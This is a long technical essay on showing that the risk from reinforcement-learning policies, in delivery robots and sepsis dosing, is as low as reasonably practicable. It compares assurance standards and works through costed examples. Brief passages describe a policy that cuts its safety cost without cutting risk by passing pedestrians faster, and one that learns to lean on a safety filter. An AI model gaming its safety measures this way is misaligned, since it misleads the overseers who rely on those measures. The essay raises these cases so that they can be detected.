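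Another example in AMLAS penalizes the number of neurons to find the simplest model that meets the safety requirements. Simplicity improves safety because people can check a simple model more easily, but a developer who stops at the simplest model that passes has deliberately stopped near the limit of what the requirements allow.

### The AMLAS-RL vehicle

Reinforcement learning does not fit AMLAS well, because the policy generates its own experience by acting and there is no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the method and try it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The third stage changes most, because the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan in place of data sets. The developers do not see the verification plan.

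The vehicle has two driven wheels and has to reach a destination. There are eight unsafe zones, which represent something like radiation or magnetism that could damage the goods, and one obstacle. Every object starts in a random place. The policy reads 48 range sensors and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle begins with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whatever it does.

Three safety requirements apply:

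- The vehicle reaches its destination with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

The 60% comes from domain knowledge and the 20 steps from a hazard analysis, which found that around 20 steps or more could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter because somebody has to recover the damaged vehicle, which puts that person at risk. The paper does not derive the 10% from that risk or explain why 5% would be too strict.

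The team chose to train for 500 episodes, based on prior experience. An episode ends when the vehicle arrives, hits the obstacle or reaches 500 time steps. That limit is longer than the vehicle's energy would really last, which gives it more chance to explore. The reward grows as the vehicle gets closer to its destination. The team subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

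Under those two penalties, one collision counts as much as 100 steps in unsafe zones, or five missions that each use the full allowance of 20. Doubling the collision penalty would probably make the vehicle more cautious, but it might then take longer routes or cross more unsafe zones to avoid the obstacle. The penalty is therefore another setting that a developer could adjust by any amount, and the study reports only one pair of values.

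After training, the developers ran 1,000 internal trials and judged that the policy met its requirements. A separate verification team then ran 500 random trials, and 250 more in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, and used software to calculate results from the model.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal trials | Random verification | Starting near obstacle | Probability model |
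|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions reaching the destination | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions ending in a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

In the trials near the obstacle, the vehicle failed two of the three requirements. The independent team had found a weakness that random starting positions had hidden. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to review all three plans.

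In the internal trials, the vehicle met the first requirement by 0.2 percentage points, or two missions in 1,000. A trial can end only with an arrival, a collision or an empty battery, so about 32% of the missions must have run out of energy. Yet the successful missions used only about 89 units on average and had 161 left. This suggests that many of the failures came from vehicles getting stuck, which further training might well have reduced. A vehicle that runs out of energy in nearly a third of its missions still meets the requirements.

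The requirement on unsafe zones is also stricter than the test of it, because it limits the time the vehicle spends in them, while the results give an average over missions. If the vehicle spent two steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and 30 on the other half, the average would be 16, but half the missions would have broken the requirement. A cost budget has the same weakness when harm depends on a bad episode rather than on the total.

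Suppose the trials near the obstacle had come out slightly better, at 60.5% and 19 steps. The team would have gone on to deployment, and nothing in the process would have led them to ask how much risk another 500 episodes might remove. If a fleet made 10,000 missions a year and the extra episodes cut collisions from 5.4% to 4.9%, they would prevent 50 collisions a year, each of which would have left a damaged vehicle to retrieve. The sacrifice would be more simulation and repeating the tests. A British operator would have to compare the two, but AMLAS-RL doesn't require that comparison once the policy has passed.

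The study also treats the safety filter as a remedy for failure. If the vehicle crashed or entered unsafe zones during deployment tests, the developers might add a component that overrides the policy with an action known to be safe. Under ALARP, the filter is an option to consider from the beginning, even for a policy that has passed every test.

The particular numbers are not fair grounds for much criticism, because Imrie and colleagues built the vehicle to demonstrate a method, and choosing 500 episodes based on experience is a normal way to start a simulation. They also plan a version with a physical robot. The weakness is that only a fail leads to more work. After a pass, the process moves to the next stage, even if the next improvement would have taken little money or effort.

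Failing a requirement does not always lead to less risk, either. AMLAS notes that when a model misses its requirements under some conditions, the team may have to reconsider the requirements themselves. Sometimes that is right, because the original figure was impossible or badly framed. But a team could also make the failed results near the obstacle pass by allowing 25 steps in unsafe zones and accepting arrival in 55% of missions. This would complete the argument again without making the vehicle any less dangerous.

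### SACE and the definition of "sufficiently safe"

AMLAS leaves the acceptable level of risk to the system safety process, so the natural place to look next is York's guidance on whole systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers a system from first concept to verification and refers developers to AMLAS for any component that uses machine learning. The current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026 and mainly revises the verification stage.

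SACE is strong on finding hazards. The developer defines where the system will operate, breaks each situation down into the decisions the system has to make, and works out what could follow from each. In one example, a robot inside a building meets an object in its path. It can carry on, slow down, change course, or stop and wait. Carrying on leads to a collision, slowing down leads to a less severe one, and stopping may cause an obstruction. The consequences also depend on what the object is. A collision might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones.

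A pavement robot company could use this analysis almost unchanged. It would learn that it needs to do something about speed near children, but not whether to slow to 4 km/h, 3 or 2. In SACE, the developer writes a safe operating concept, a set of requirements that must provide "sufficient mitigation" for every hazardous scenario, and the developer has to define "sufficient".

The top claim of a SACE safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The diagram includes a space for the definition of "sufficiently safe" and a marker for a separate argument that the definition is acceptable. SACE provides templates for most of the supporting arguments, but not for that one. It explains that the definition is hard to settle because people may not tolerate the same risk from a machine as from a person, autonomy brings new risks along with its benefits, and the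 ethics are complicated. SACE assumes that an acceptable definition exists and says that detailed guidance on choosing one "will be provided in a separate document".

That sentence is still in the future tense in version 1.1, four years after the first issue. York researchers have published on related questions. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* proposes a general definition of AI safety, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* announces the BIG argument, a York framework for assembling a whole safety case. Neither would by itself be enough for a company to work out how many collisions are too many.

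SACE uses driverless cars to illustrate the difficulty, citing the three comparisons with human drivers that the Law Commissions put forward. It adds the possibility of judging a vehicle in specific scenarios instead of by its overall average, which should spread risk more fairly. For the robots, this would mean a separate risk limit for people with white canes, or for the pavement beside a bus shelter. Separate limits are a better criterion than a single total, but a company could meet all of them without making a cheap improvement that would reduce risk further.

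A note in SACE points out that the people who bear a risk are often not those who decide whether it is acceptable, an issue the other York documents barely touch. With a driverless car, for example, automotive engineers judge the risk that passengers and other road users bear. The note therefore recommends that developers document and communicate their basis for accepting the risk. The pedestrians in the robot company's city haven't agreed to any risk, and they would learn much more from a record of what else the company could have done, and why it didn't, than from a bare record that the policy met an internal limit.

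Part of SACE does require more than meeting a limit. When a system strays outside the conditions its developers planned for, as when a field robot is caught in snow, it must follow a strategy that minimises the risk. The developer must also minimise the risk from unsafe transitions in and out of those conditions. Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because it doesn't let the developer weigh a reduction in risk against the sacrifice needed to achieve it, but SACE explains the argument as minimising the risk "to an acceptable level" and requires the strategy to take account of the risks that stakeholders are willing to hold. The developer therefore still needs an outside definition of acceptable risk. The requirement to minimise also applies only to the exceptional part of the system's operation.

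Neither AMLAS nor SACE mentions ALARP in its main text. *4.2 Risk acceptance*, part of the guidance on robotics and autonomous systems from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, says that some regulatory regimes have very clear criteria for judging whether risk reduction is acceptable, and gives ALARP as the example. It says that in other cases the developer may need a more ad hoc justification. A British company could therefore use ALARP as the definition that SACE leaves open, but it would then need more evidence than trials can provide by themselves. Trials can establish whether a policy collides less than once per 10,000 deliveries, but whether its risk is ALARP also depends on policies the company has not trained and distances it has not tried.

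### UL 4600 asks for reasons

UL 4600 takes a different approach. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published it in 2020, and Koopman was a principal author. It is intended mainly for driverless road vehicles. The York guidance recommends it as a companion.

UL 4600 requires a developer to produce a safety case and gives long lists of prompts, which are topics the safety case should cover. It does not prescribe sensors or training methods. The developer must always address some prompts, may leave others out with a recorded justification, and may treat the rest as suggestions. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is complete and well supported. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for a road test, so the developer has to define "acceptably safe" for its product and defend that definition.

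The requirement to justify omissions applies to topics left out of an argument, while ONR's similar-sounding question about why a duty-holder shouldn't do more applies to risk-reducing measures the duty-holder has declined to take. For example, the robot company can leave out a prompt about driving at motorway speeds with a one-line justification, because its robots never go near a motorway. For a prompt about pedestrians with impaired sight, the company has to show how the robots deal with them, and could do so by presenting tests at a distance of 50 centimetres. An assessor might well ask why the distance isn't 60, but the rule on omissions doesn't require the company to answer, because it hasn't left out a topic.

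UL 4600 requires more after deployment. It relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. The robot company might claim that its robots pass within 30 centimetres of a moving pedestrian no more than once per 1,000 deliveries. If the fleet records 1.4 such passes per 1,000 deliveries, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to find out why and fix the robots or revise the argument. This is much better than waiting for injuries, especially for a fleet whose serious accidents would be very rare.

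If the fleet records 0.3 passes, the indicator does not trigger, even if a new sensor comes on the market that could halve the figure for £10 a robot. Indicators of this kind are built to detect when a system is worse than its safety case claims, so they don't show whether it could reasonably be improved.

### How Waymo supplies its own criterion

Waymo, for example, sets out how it uses that freedom in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). Its top-level aim is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive safety standards. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, and applies acceptance criteria to the risks that remain. The company also accepts that it has to argue that these criteria are sufficient as a set and that its methods of checking them are credible, which is the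 argument SACE leaves a marker for.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 paper by Favaro and colleagues, describes how a company decides in practice whether to release a new version of its driving software. Reviewers assess the version's remaining risk against a range of criteria, and the company then approves or rejects the release through its governance process. Using several criteria has the advantage Koopman sees in multiple thresholds, which is that a good average cannot hide a serious problem elsewhere.

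A British lawyer might read the word "unreasonable" as implying something like ALARP, since a risk hardly seems reasonable if the developer could remove most of it for a few hundred pounds. But release reviewers naturally concentrate on the version submitted to them. If the robot company copied the approach, its reviewers would compare the policy that collides 0.8 times with their criteria and approve it. They wouldn't consider the policy that one more night of training would produce unless somebody raised it, because it is not a candidate for release.

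### Why the criterion is open, and the gap this leaves

There are good reasons not to set a number for acceptable risk in a general standard. AMLAS has users in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and no single failure rate would suit both a cancer screening system and a wildfire alarm. The law also differs between countries and industries. In a component standard, a number would also have to account for the rest of the system, because a model may be acceptable only when there is an independent emergency brake. And a group of university engineers has no obvious authority to decide how much risk a city's pedestrians should bear.

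A fixed target also helps testers. An independent team can check a policy against a limit of 1.0, but cannot easily check whether it is "as good as you could reasonably have made it". Under AMLAS, developers don't see the verification data, but if they have the policy retested after every extra night of training, they will gradually learn what the hidden tests contain.

These arguments justify leaving the number open, but not assuming that the answer will always be a number. In all four documents, the developer can complete the argument by defining what is acceptable and showing that the system achieves it. ALARP instead compares the system with the next available improvement, so even if the company cut its limit from 1.0 to 0.7 and met it, it would still have to answer the question about the next night.

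The company can close this gap fairly easily in its documentation. It can define "sufficiently safe" as meeting its limit of 1.0 with no further reasonably practicable measure available. In the AMLAS development log, it can record the rejected candidate policies, with their collision rates and late parcels, as well as the one it chose. In its training plan, it can commit to continue training for some time after the first policy passes, so that it has later policies to compare with that one. None of this conflicts with the York guidance or UL 4600, and much of the evidence would come from work they already require. But the company has to add these steps itself, and an assessor who checks only for conformity would not notice if they were missing.

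| Document | What the developer produces | Where the acceptance criterion comes from | What forces a further reduction after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A safety case for one machine-learned component, in six stages | System safety requirements, based on an existing system, standards or stakeholders | Nothing, beyond choosing the best of the models already trained |
| AMLAS-RL | The same, with plans for training, testing and verification in place of data sets | The same; in the vehicle study, domain knowledge and a hazard analysis | Nothing; only a failed test reopens the work |
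| SACE | A safety case for the whole autonomous system | A definition of "sufficiently safe" from outside the guidance | A duty to minimise risk outside the planned operating conditions, to an acceptable level |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that answers the standard's prompts, with indicators to watch in service | The developer, who must defend it | Nothing while the indicators stay within their thresholds |

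## Listing the options and counting what each one costs

The robot company has a limit, a policy that meets it and a process standard to follow. To show that its risk is ALARP, it now needs an option appraisal, which lists the further measures available, the risk each would remove and the sacrifice each would require. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, HSE told operators to look for such measures systematically. It expected most of them to find something more they could do short of shutting the plant. HSE has since withdrawn the document, but a systematic search will usually find further measures for a trained policy too.

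### Options that remove the hazard go first

HSE's design guidance recommends starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. It treats the safe limits of operation as part of a design, so limits on where, when and how fast the robots travel belong on the list. They belong above a safety filter because keeping robots off a street removes the risk of their hitting anyone there.

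Suppose 12 of the 80 yearly collisions happen outside two schools while children are arriving or leaving. Rerouting the robots at those times would prevent all 12 and perhaps cause one elsewhere. A stricter filter might prevent half of them, but it would also halt robots unnecessarily all over the city. Engineers who work on the policy could easily overlook the detour because it doesn't change the policy, so the people who plan the routes should help write the list of options.

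### Turning a setting into a list

To measure how a risk reduction would affect the robots' work, the company has to specify an amount, such as 60 centimetres from pedestrians rather than "more distance". It can then run a sweep, which means choosing a range for each setting and measuring risk and task performance at several points within it. The range should extend until the robots plainly stop being useful, because otherwise the company won't know which risk reductions it has rejected.

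The points need not be evenly spaced, and it makes sense to test more of them around step changes in risk or sacrifice. On a pavement 1.8 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide and a person 50 centimetres wide leave 70 centimetres of free space. A robot with a margin of 60 centimetres can just get past, while one with a margin of 80 has to wait. Deliveries on such streets will slow abruptly somewhere between those two margins, even if the margin is increased gradually. HSE considers its method of working down from the safest option particularly useful for finding such step changes.

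Training results also depend on the random seed, which sets the policy's starting values and the order of its experience, so two policies with identical settings but different seeds can behave differently. Suppose five seeds under the present budget give 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 collisions per 10,000 deliveries, and five under a tighter budget give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The averages are 0.80 and 0.66. A company that trained only once at each budget could get 0.6 from the looser one and 0.8 from the tighter one, and conclude that tightening the budget made the robots more dangerous. It should record the result for every seed as well as the average, because it will deploy only one of these policies.

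Some settings are much cheaper to sweep than others. For training time, the company can save a copy of the policy after each night, so one long run per seed supplies every point. Changing a filter threshold, or a margin that the robot enforces outside the policy, requires new tests but no new training. A budget normally needs a new policy for each value. If a full training run takes ten nights at £400 a night, five budgets with five seeds each take 25 runs and cost £100,000. A year's collisions cost £16,000 in total at £200 each, so the company could hardly justify spending that much to compare budgets. Testing every combination would be far worse, since five points on each of four settings make 625 combinations. It is better to vary one setting at a time and then test a few combinations near the most promising points.

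*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compared policies that chose drug doses every one, two, four or eight hours. It plotted each policy's estimated performance against the amount of patient data supporting the estimate, which makes it easy to spot a policy whose high estimate is based on very few patients.

### Policies that accept the budget as an input

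*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that can be given a new limit on safety cost without retraining. The policy is trained on recorded episodes whose total reward and safety cost are known. At each step, it learns to predict the recorded action from what the system observed and the reward and safety cost still to come. In use, the operator enters two numbers, a target reward and a safety cost limit, and after each step the software subtracts the reward earned from the first and the cost incurred from the second.

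Bai and colleagues tried this on 34 simulated tasks, each with three budgets and five seeds. On the driving tasks, the policies used an average of 71% of their budget and scored 0.69 on a scale from the worst recorded drive (0) to the best (1). With such a policy, the robot company could test five budgets with five training runs costing £20,000, instead of 25 runs costing £100,000.

The budget is only a request, however, and the policy may not keep to it. On five of the 34 tasks, the average safety cost exceeded the budget, in one case by a factor of about 2.5. Bai and colleagues explain why with a bound on the gap between what the operator requests and what the policy delivers. The bound is proportional to

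$$\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2$$

where α is the smallest share of recorded episodes that match the request. If one episode in ten matches, this factor is 12, and if one in a thousand matches, it is 1,002. An ALARP appraisal is mainly about budgets tighter than present practice, which are the ones with the fewest recorded examples.

Suppose the company trains a policy of this kind, using the seconds a robot spends within half a metre of a pedestrian as its safety cost, and gets these results:

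| Budget requested per delivery | Time measured | Collisions per 10,000 | Parcels on time | Deliveries abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 24 seconds | 0.80 | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 seconds | 17 seconds | 0.70 | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.62 | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 0.61 | 94.0% | 3.0% |

At the tightest setting the policy misses its budget, abandons 3% of deliveries and is hardly any safer than at 10 seconds. The company should plot the measured time rather than the requested time, and look at each budget separately, because safety costs of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.9 times the budget average less than 1 even though the last is over budget.

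The safety cost in this example is time near people rather than collisions, because a run-time budget has to decrease gradually. A single collision would use up the company's allowance for 10,000 deliveries, and the amount remaining would give the policy no useful information. Time near people accumulates during a delivery, but the company has to check separately that reducing it also reduces collisions.

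Keeping to several budgets at once is harder. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier policy of this type broke its limits badly when given combinations of budgets it had not seen in training. Each additional budget also made it slower to choose an action. Their own design gives each budget its own small network and combines the networks' predictions. It worked better with new combinations and took 37% less time per decision. A company that wants to limit both time near pedestrians and hard braking should still test the exact pairs of budgets it might use.

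### How each setting helps and how it goes wrong

More training lowers risk because the policy encounters rare situations more often, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. People tend to forget to count the testing afterwards as part of the sacrifice. Testing accounts for £2,600 of the £3,000 cost of the extra night of training, and other safety fixes may have to wait while the test team is busy.

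The extra practice helps only if the simulator resembles the street. If simulated pedestrians never change direction, the policy gets no practice at avoiding those who do. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of a similar mismatch on insulin dosing. Doctors make decisions at irregular times, but researchers usually average the records into regular blocks before training. In a trial on 30 simulated patients, policies trained on four-hour blocks performed up to 60% worse than those trained on unaltered records. Evaluations on the altered data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The robot company should therefore measure risk in conditions that training did not include.

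More training can also teach a policy to reduce its safety cost without reducing the risk. For example, if the safety cost counts the seconds a robot spends near people, the robot can lower it by passing them faster. The company would notice this only if it also recorded speeds and collisions.

A filter can catch a policy's mistakes whatever their cause, including mistakes in situations that training didn't cover. But it can also block safe actions, and these false blocks can greatly outnumber the correct ones. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested doctors as the filter. In a mock ward, 38 doctors saw drug doses that they believed an AI had recommended, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were giving the doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29%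 of the safe ones. If 20 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, these rates would produce about 17 correct stops and 284 unnecessary ones. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, so doctors might well intervene less often in a real ward.

Filters also take time to run. A robot moving at 4 km/h travels 22 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds that a slow filter might need, which is almost half of a 50-centimetre margin. If the filter is on during training, the policy rarely experiences the collisions that the filter prevents, and can learn to drive straight at people and rely on the filter to stop the robot. Tests with the filter on will not reveal this, so the company should repeat them with it off to measure the risk when something like a dirty lens disables the filter.

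A tighter budget pushes the policy towards safer actions, but the safest action is often to do nothing. On the driving tasks that Bai and colleagues report, an older method called CPQ used only 6% of its budget on average and earned slightly less reward than the worst drive in the recorded data. Such a policy would score well on safety but be useless for driving. A robot that freezes in the street also creates a risk, since a wheelchair user may have to go into the road to get round it. The appraisal should therefore count abandoned deliveries and the time robots spend blocking the pavement.

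A larger margin gives both the robot and the pedestrian more time to react, but it reduces the number of deliveries each robot can make. If the average delivery takes 21 minutes instead of 20, the company needs about 5% more robots to do the same work, and the fleet spends 5% longer among pedestrians, which offsets part of the benefit. Stopping earlier and more often also creates a risk that a jogger or cyclist will run into the robot from behind. A safety cost based on the people in front of the robot would omit this risk.

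### The whole sacrifice and the whole fleet

Changing a filter threshold from 2% to 1% is a matter of editing one number. Suppose it has these effects in the first year:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for the sweep | £50 |
| Repeating the tests of the whole robot | £2,600 |
| 600 more late parcels at £5 | £3,000 |
| 100 trips to free stuck robots at £15 | £1,500 |
| Fewer repairs to damaged robots | −£400 |
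| **Total sacrifice** | **£6,750** |

Computing is less than 1% of the total cost. If the stricter filter prevents 16 collisions but leads to two new ones in which cyclists run into halted robots, the company should record a benefit of 14 collisions. The £5 for a late parcel covers only the company's loss. If some parcels contain medicine, a delay could harm the customer, and the appraisal should list that harm separately.

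HSE also expects design decisions to consider the whole life of a system, including maintenance and foreseeable modifications. If the company retrains its policy four times a year and has to recheck the filter each time, the £2,600 cost becomes £10,400 a year.

A larger fleet can, however, make extra training worthwhile, because the company pays for the training once and every robot can run a copy of the same policy, whereas each loading bay needs its own guard rail. In one city, the extra night of training costs £3,000 and brings a first-year benefit of £2,000. If the company operates in ten similar cities, the same night brings a benefit of £20,000.

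The sacrifice does grow a little, because each new place may need its own checks. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, interviewed a manufacturer of breast-screening software that runs its model again at every new site and recalibrates it if necessary. At £600 for each of the nine additional cities, the total would be £8,400, which is still well below the benefit. Losses from late parcels, however, grow in proportion to the number of cities. A stricter filter that loses £3,000 in one city would lose £30,000 in ten. A growing company therefore finds it harder to justify refusing training and other measures that it pays for once.

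### Measures that change each other's value

The combined benefit of two measures is rarely the sum of their separate benefits. Slowing down at bus shelters, for example, would prevent 15 of the 20 collisions there. Suppose a stricter filter on its own would prevent 16 collisions, 12 at the shelters and 4 elsewhere. Once the robots slow down, only five collisions remain at the shelters. The filter might prevent three of these and the four elsewhere, so adding it would prevent seven more collisions, for a total of 22 rather than 31.

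The filter would still cause roughly the same number of false blocks, so the sacrifice for each collision it prevents more than doubles. The company should judge the filter on the policy and routes it will use. HSE's preference for removing hazards first provides a sensible order for doing this. For any two measures likely to overlap, the company can run tests with neither, with each alone, and with both.

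Some options reduce risk more in combination than the sum of what they achieve separately. For example, a slow filter that uses up 22 centimetres of a 50-centimetre margin leaves 28 centimetres for braking. Widening the margin to 60 centimetres raises that to 38.

Filters can also depend directly on the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a run-time check to catch isolated unsafe actions that an average would hide. The check's threshold depends on the remaining budget and time. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calculates in advance whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely and removes any action that would leave too little.

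Both designs stop a policy from exceeding its budget, but the check can become more lenient after a quiet start. Suppose a robot may spend 30 seconds near people during a 20-minute delivery and has used five of them after 15 minutes. If the threshold is the remaining budget divided by the remaining time, the allowance rises from 1.5 seconds per minute to 5. Pedestrians on the last street then get less protection than those on the first, with no reason they could be expected to accept. A fixed minimum level of strictness would prevent this.

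### An appraisal from intensive care

A project at the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary shows how much of this work a careful team can do, and what a full appraisal would add. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors still don't know the best way to dose these drugs. The policy learned from American hospital records, and its reward depended mainly on whether the patient was alive after 90 days and to a lesser extent on organ function.

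Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant went through the treatment process step by step, asking what could be missing, unnecessary, late or wrong. They identified six hazards involving vasopressors and studied one in detail, a sudden change of dose, which can make blood pressure collapse or cause a dangerous heart rhythm. They found 19 possible causes. Five were in the design or training of the policy, and others included a kinked tube and a nurse's miscalculation. The doctor would make an initial decision before seeing the policy's advice, and would always make the final one.

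The team then tested the policy on the records of 2,160 patients. For 35% of them, it recommended at least one jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, between no drug and the highest dose. Jia and colleagues made two changes. They gave the policy the difference from the previous dose as an additional input, and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

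$$\lambda_2 \max\left(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\ 0\right)$$

Here *V*<sub>change</sub> is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ₂ sets the weight of the penalty. Since λ₂ can take any value, this is a continuous mitigation. The 2021 article reports the dose jumps, and an earlier account by Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, supplies the other two measures:

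| Measure | Doctors | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a large dose jump | 60 (3%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (8%) |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The changes reduced the number of patients with large jumps by 77.5%. They also cut the policy's estimated advantage over the doctors by about three-quarters, from 3.74 to 0.91. This loss is much more serious than a late parcel, because the reward mainly represents survival. If the estimates are right, more patients could die of other causes under the smoother policy, and an appraisal would have to weigh those deaths against the harm from sudden dose changes. But the estimates come from a model fitted to old records, and Frost and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust such evaluations.

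The team required that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", and it accepted 8% as close to 3%. For an ALARP decision, the obvious next step would be to test a range of values for λ₂. A heavier penalty might have brought the 170 patients down towards 60, or a lighter one might have kept more of the reward, but the articles report only one modified policy. The team also made both changes together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the additional input, which might have involved very little sacrifice on its own.

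The threshold also misses some large dose changes. The lowest non-zero dose is 0.04 and the highest is 0.786, so a jump between them is 0.746, just under the threshold of 0.75. A policy could learn to give the lowest dose before jumping to the highest, and neither the penalty nor the test would count the jump. Recording the full distribution of dose changes would reveal this.

Abrupt dosing was still a problem in 2024, when *ICU-Sepsis*, a benchmark for comparing such policies, cited the 2020 study and listed sudden vasopressor changes among its own limitations. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) had already extended the approach to four hazards in a related policy, the AI Clinician, including giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. The team chose, by trial and error, a penalty of 30 points for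 each unsafe decision. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original policy recommended 20,079, and the retrained policy recommended 18,929.

The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but Festor and colleagues point out that some fall was inevitable because the second figure includes the new penalties. To measure the loss properly, they would have had to score both policies on the original reward.

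The study also did not test an obvious alternative, a rule-based filter. According to University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the initial concern was that the policy had no fixed rules to prevent plainly dangerous decisions. The four hazards have exact definitions, so a filter with four rules could have blocked all 18,929 remaining cases. It would also have blocked some correct decisions, such as keeping blood pressure high in certain patients with brain injuries. A hospital would want to compare the penalty, the filter, and the two together.

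Doctors also filter out bad advice, and the most recent evidence suggests that they catch much of it, but not all. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 patients improved on the original doctors' decisions overall, but were significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave six complex decisions to 228 American critical care doctors. Always following the AI would have produced the best treatment 31.8% of the time, while doctors who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time.

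## Applying the gross disproportion test to a continuous setting

After measuring risk and sacrifice at several values of a setting, a company has to choose one. Unlike a guard rail, the setting can be tightened by any amount, so the company has to compare sacrifice with benefit at every step. It keeps tightening while the next step's sacrifice is at most *g* times the value of the harm that step removes. The disproportion factor *g* is the multiple of the benefit that the sacrifice may reach before the company may refuse the measure.

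### The rule for one setting

Let *x* be the setting, with larger values meaning tighter. *R*(*x*) is the expected harm per year, in money, and *S*(*x*) is the yearly sacrifice. A step from *x* to *x* + Δ is required if

$$S(x+\Delta) - S(x) \le g\,\big[R(x) - R(x+\Delta)\big]$$

Dividing both sides by Δ and making the step very small turns the differences into slopes. Tightening then stops where

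$$S'(x) = -g\,R'(x)$$

The minus sign is needed because *R*′ is negative, since harm falls as the setting tightens. With curves of the usual shape, *S*(*x*) + *gR*(*x*) is also smallest at this point. A company with *g* = 3 therefore counts each pound of harm to other people as three pounds of its own money.

Suppose the delivery company also runs heavier robots that carry groceries along cycle lanes. A collision with one does £20,000 of harm on average, rather than £200. The cost budget is the number of seconds per delivery that a robot may spend within half a metre of a person. The fleet makes a million deliveries a year, and the only sacrifice is late deliveries, at £5 each. These figures are illustrative.

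| Budget (seconds) | Collisions a year | Harm a year | Extra late deliveries | Sacrifice a year | Sacrifice ÷ benefit for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (present) | 40 | £800,000 | 0 | £0 | – |
| 15 | 24 | £480,000 | 12,000 | £60,000 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 16 | £320,000 | 32,000 | £160,000 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 8 | £160,000 | 96,000 | £480,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | £64,000 | 320,000 | £1,600,000 | 11.7 |

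Going from 10 seconds to 5 adds £320,000 of sacrifice and prevents eight collisions, worth £160,000, so the ratio is 2.0. With *g* = 1, the company may stay at 10. With *g* = 3, it has to go to 5 but may refuse to go to 2. The same is true with *g* = 10, because the ratio for going from 5 to 2 is 11.7. Comparing totals gives the same result at *g* = 3, since *S* + *gR* is lowest at 5 seconds (£960,000, against £1.12 million at 10 and £1.79 million at 2).

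Stopping at the first step that fails is reliable only if the ratios keep rising, and sometimes they don't. Suppose that widening a robot's margin from 60 to 70 centimetres costs £40,000, because the robots now have to wait behind people on narrow pavements, and prevents £10,000 of harm. Widening it further to 80 centimetres costs only £10,000 more, since the robots are already waiting, and prevents another £20,000 of harm. At *g* = 3, the step to 70 fails with a ratio of 4, but the two steps together pass with a ratio of 1.7. To avoid missing such cases, the company should calculate *S* + *gR* across the whole range it tested and find the lowest value.

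### The shadow price of a budget

For a cost budget, the sacrifice has a direct connection with the mathematics of training. Let *V*(*d*) be the most reward that any policy can earn on average while keeping its expected safety cost within *d*. Many training methods look for this policy by attaching a price λ to safety cost, and maximising

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

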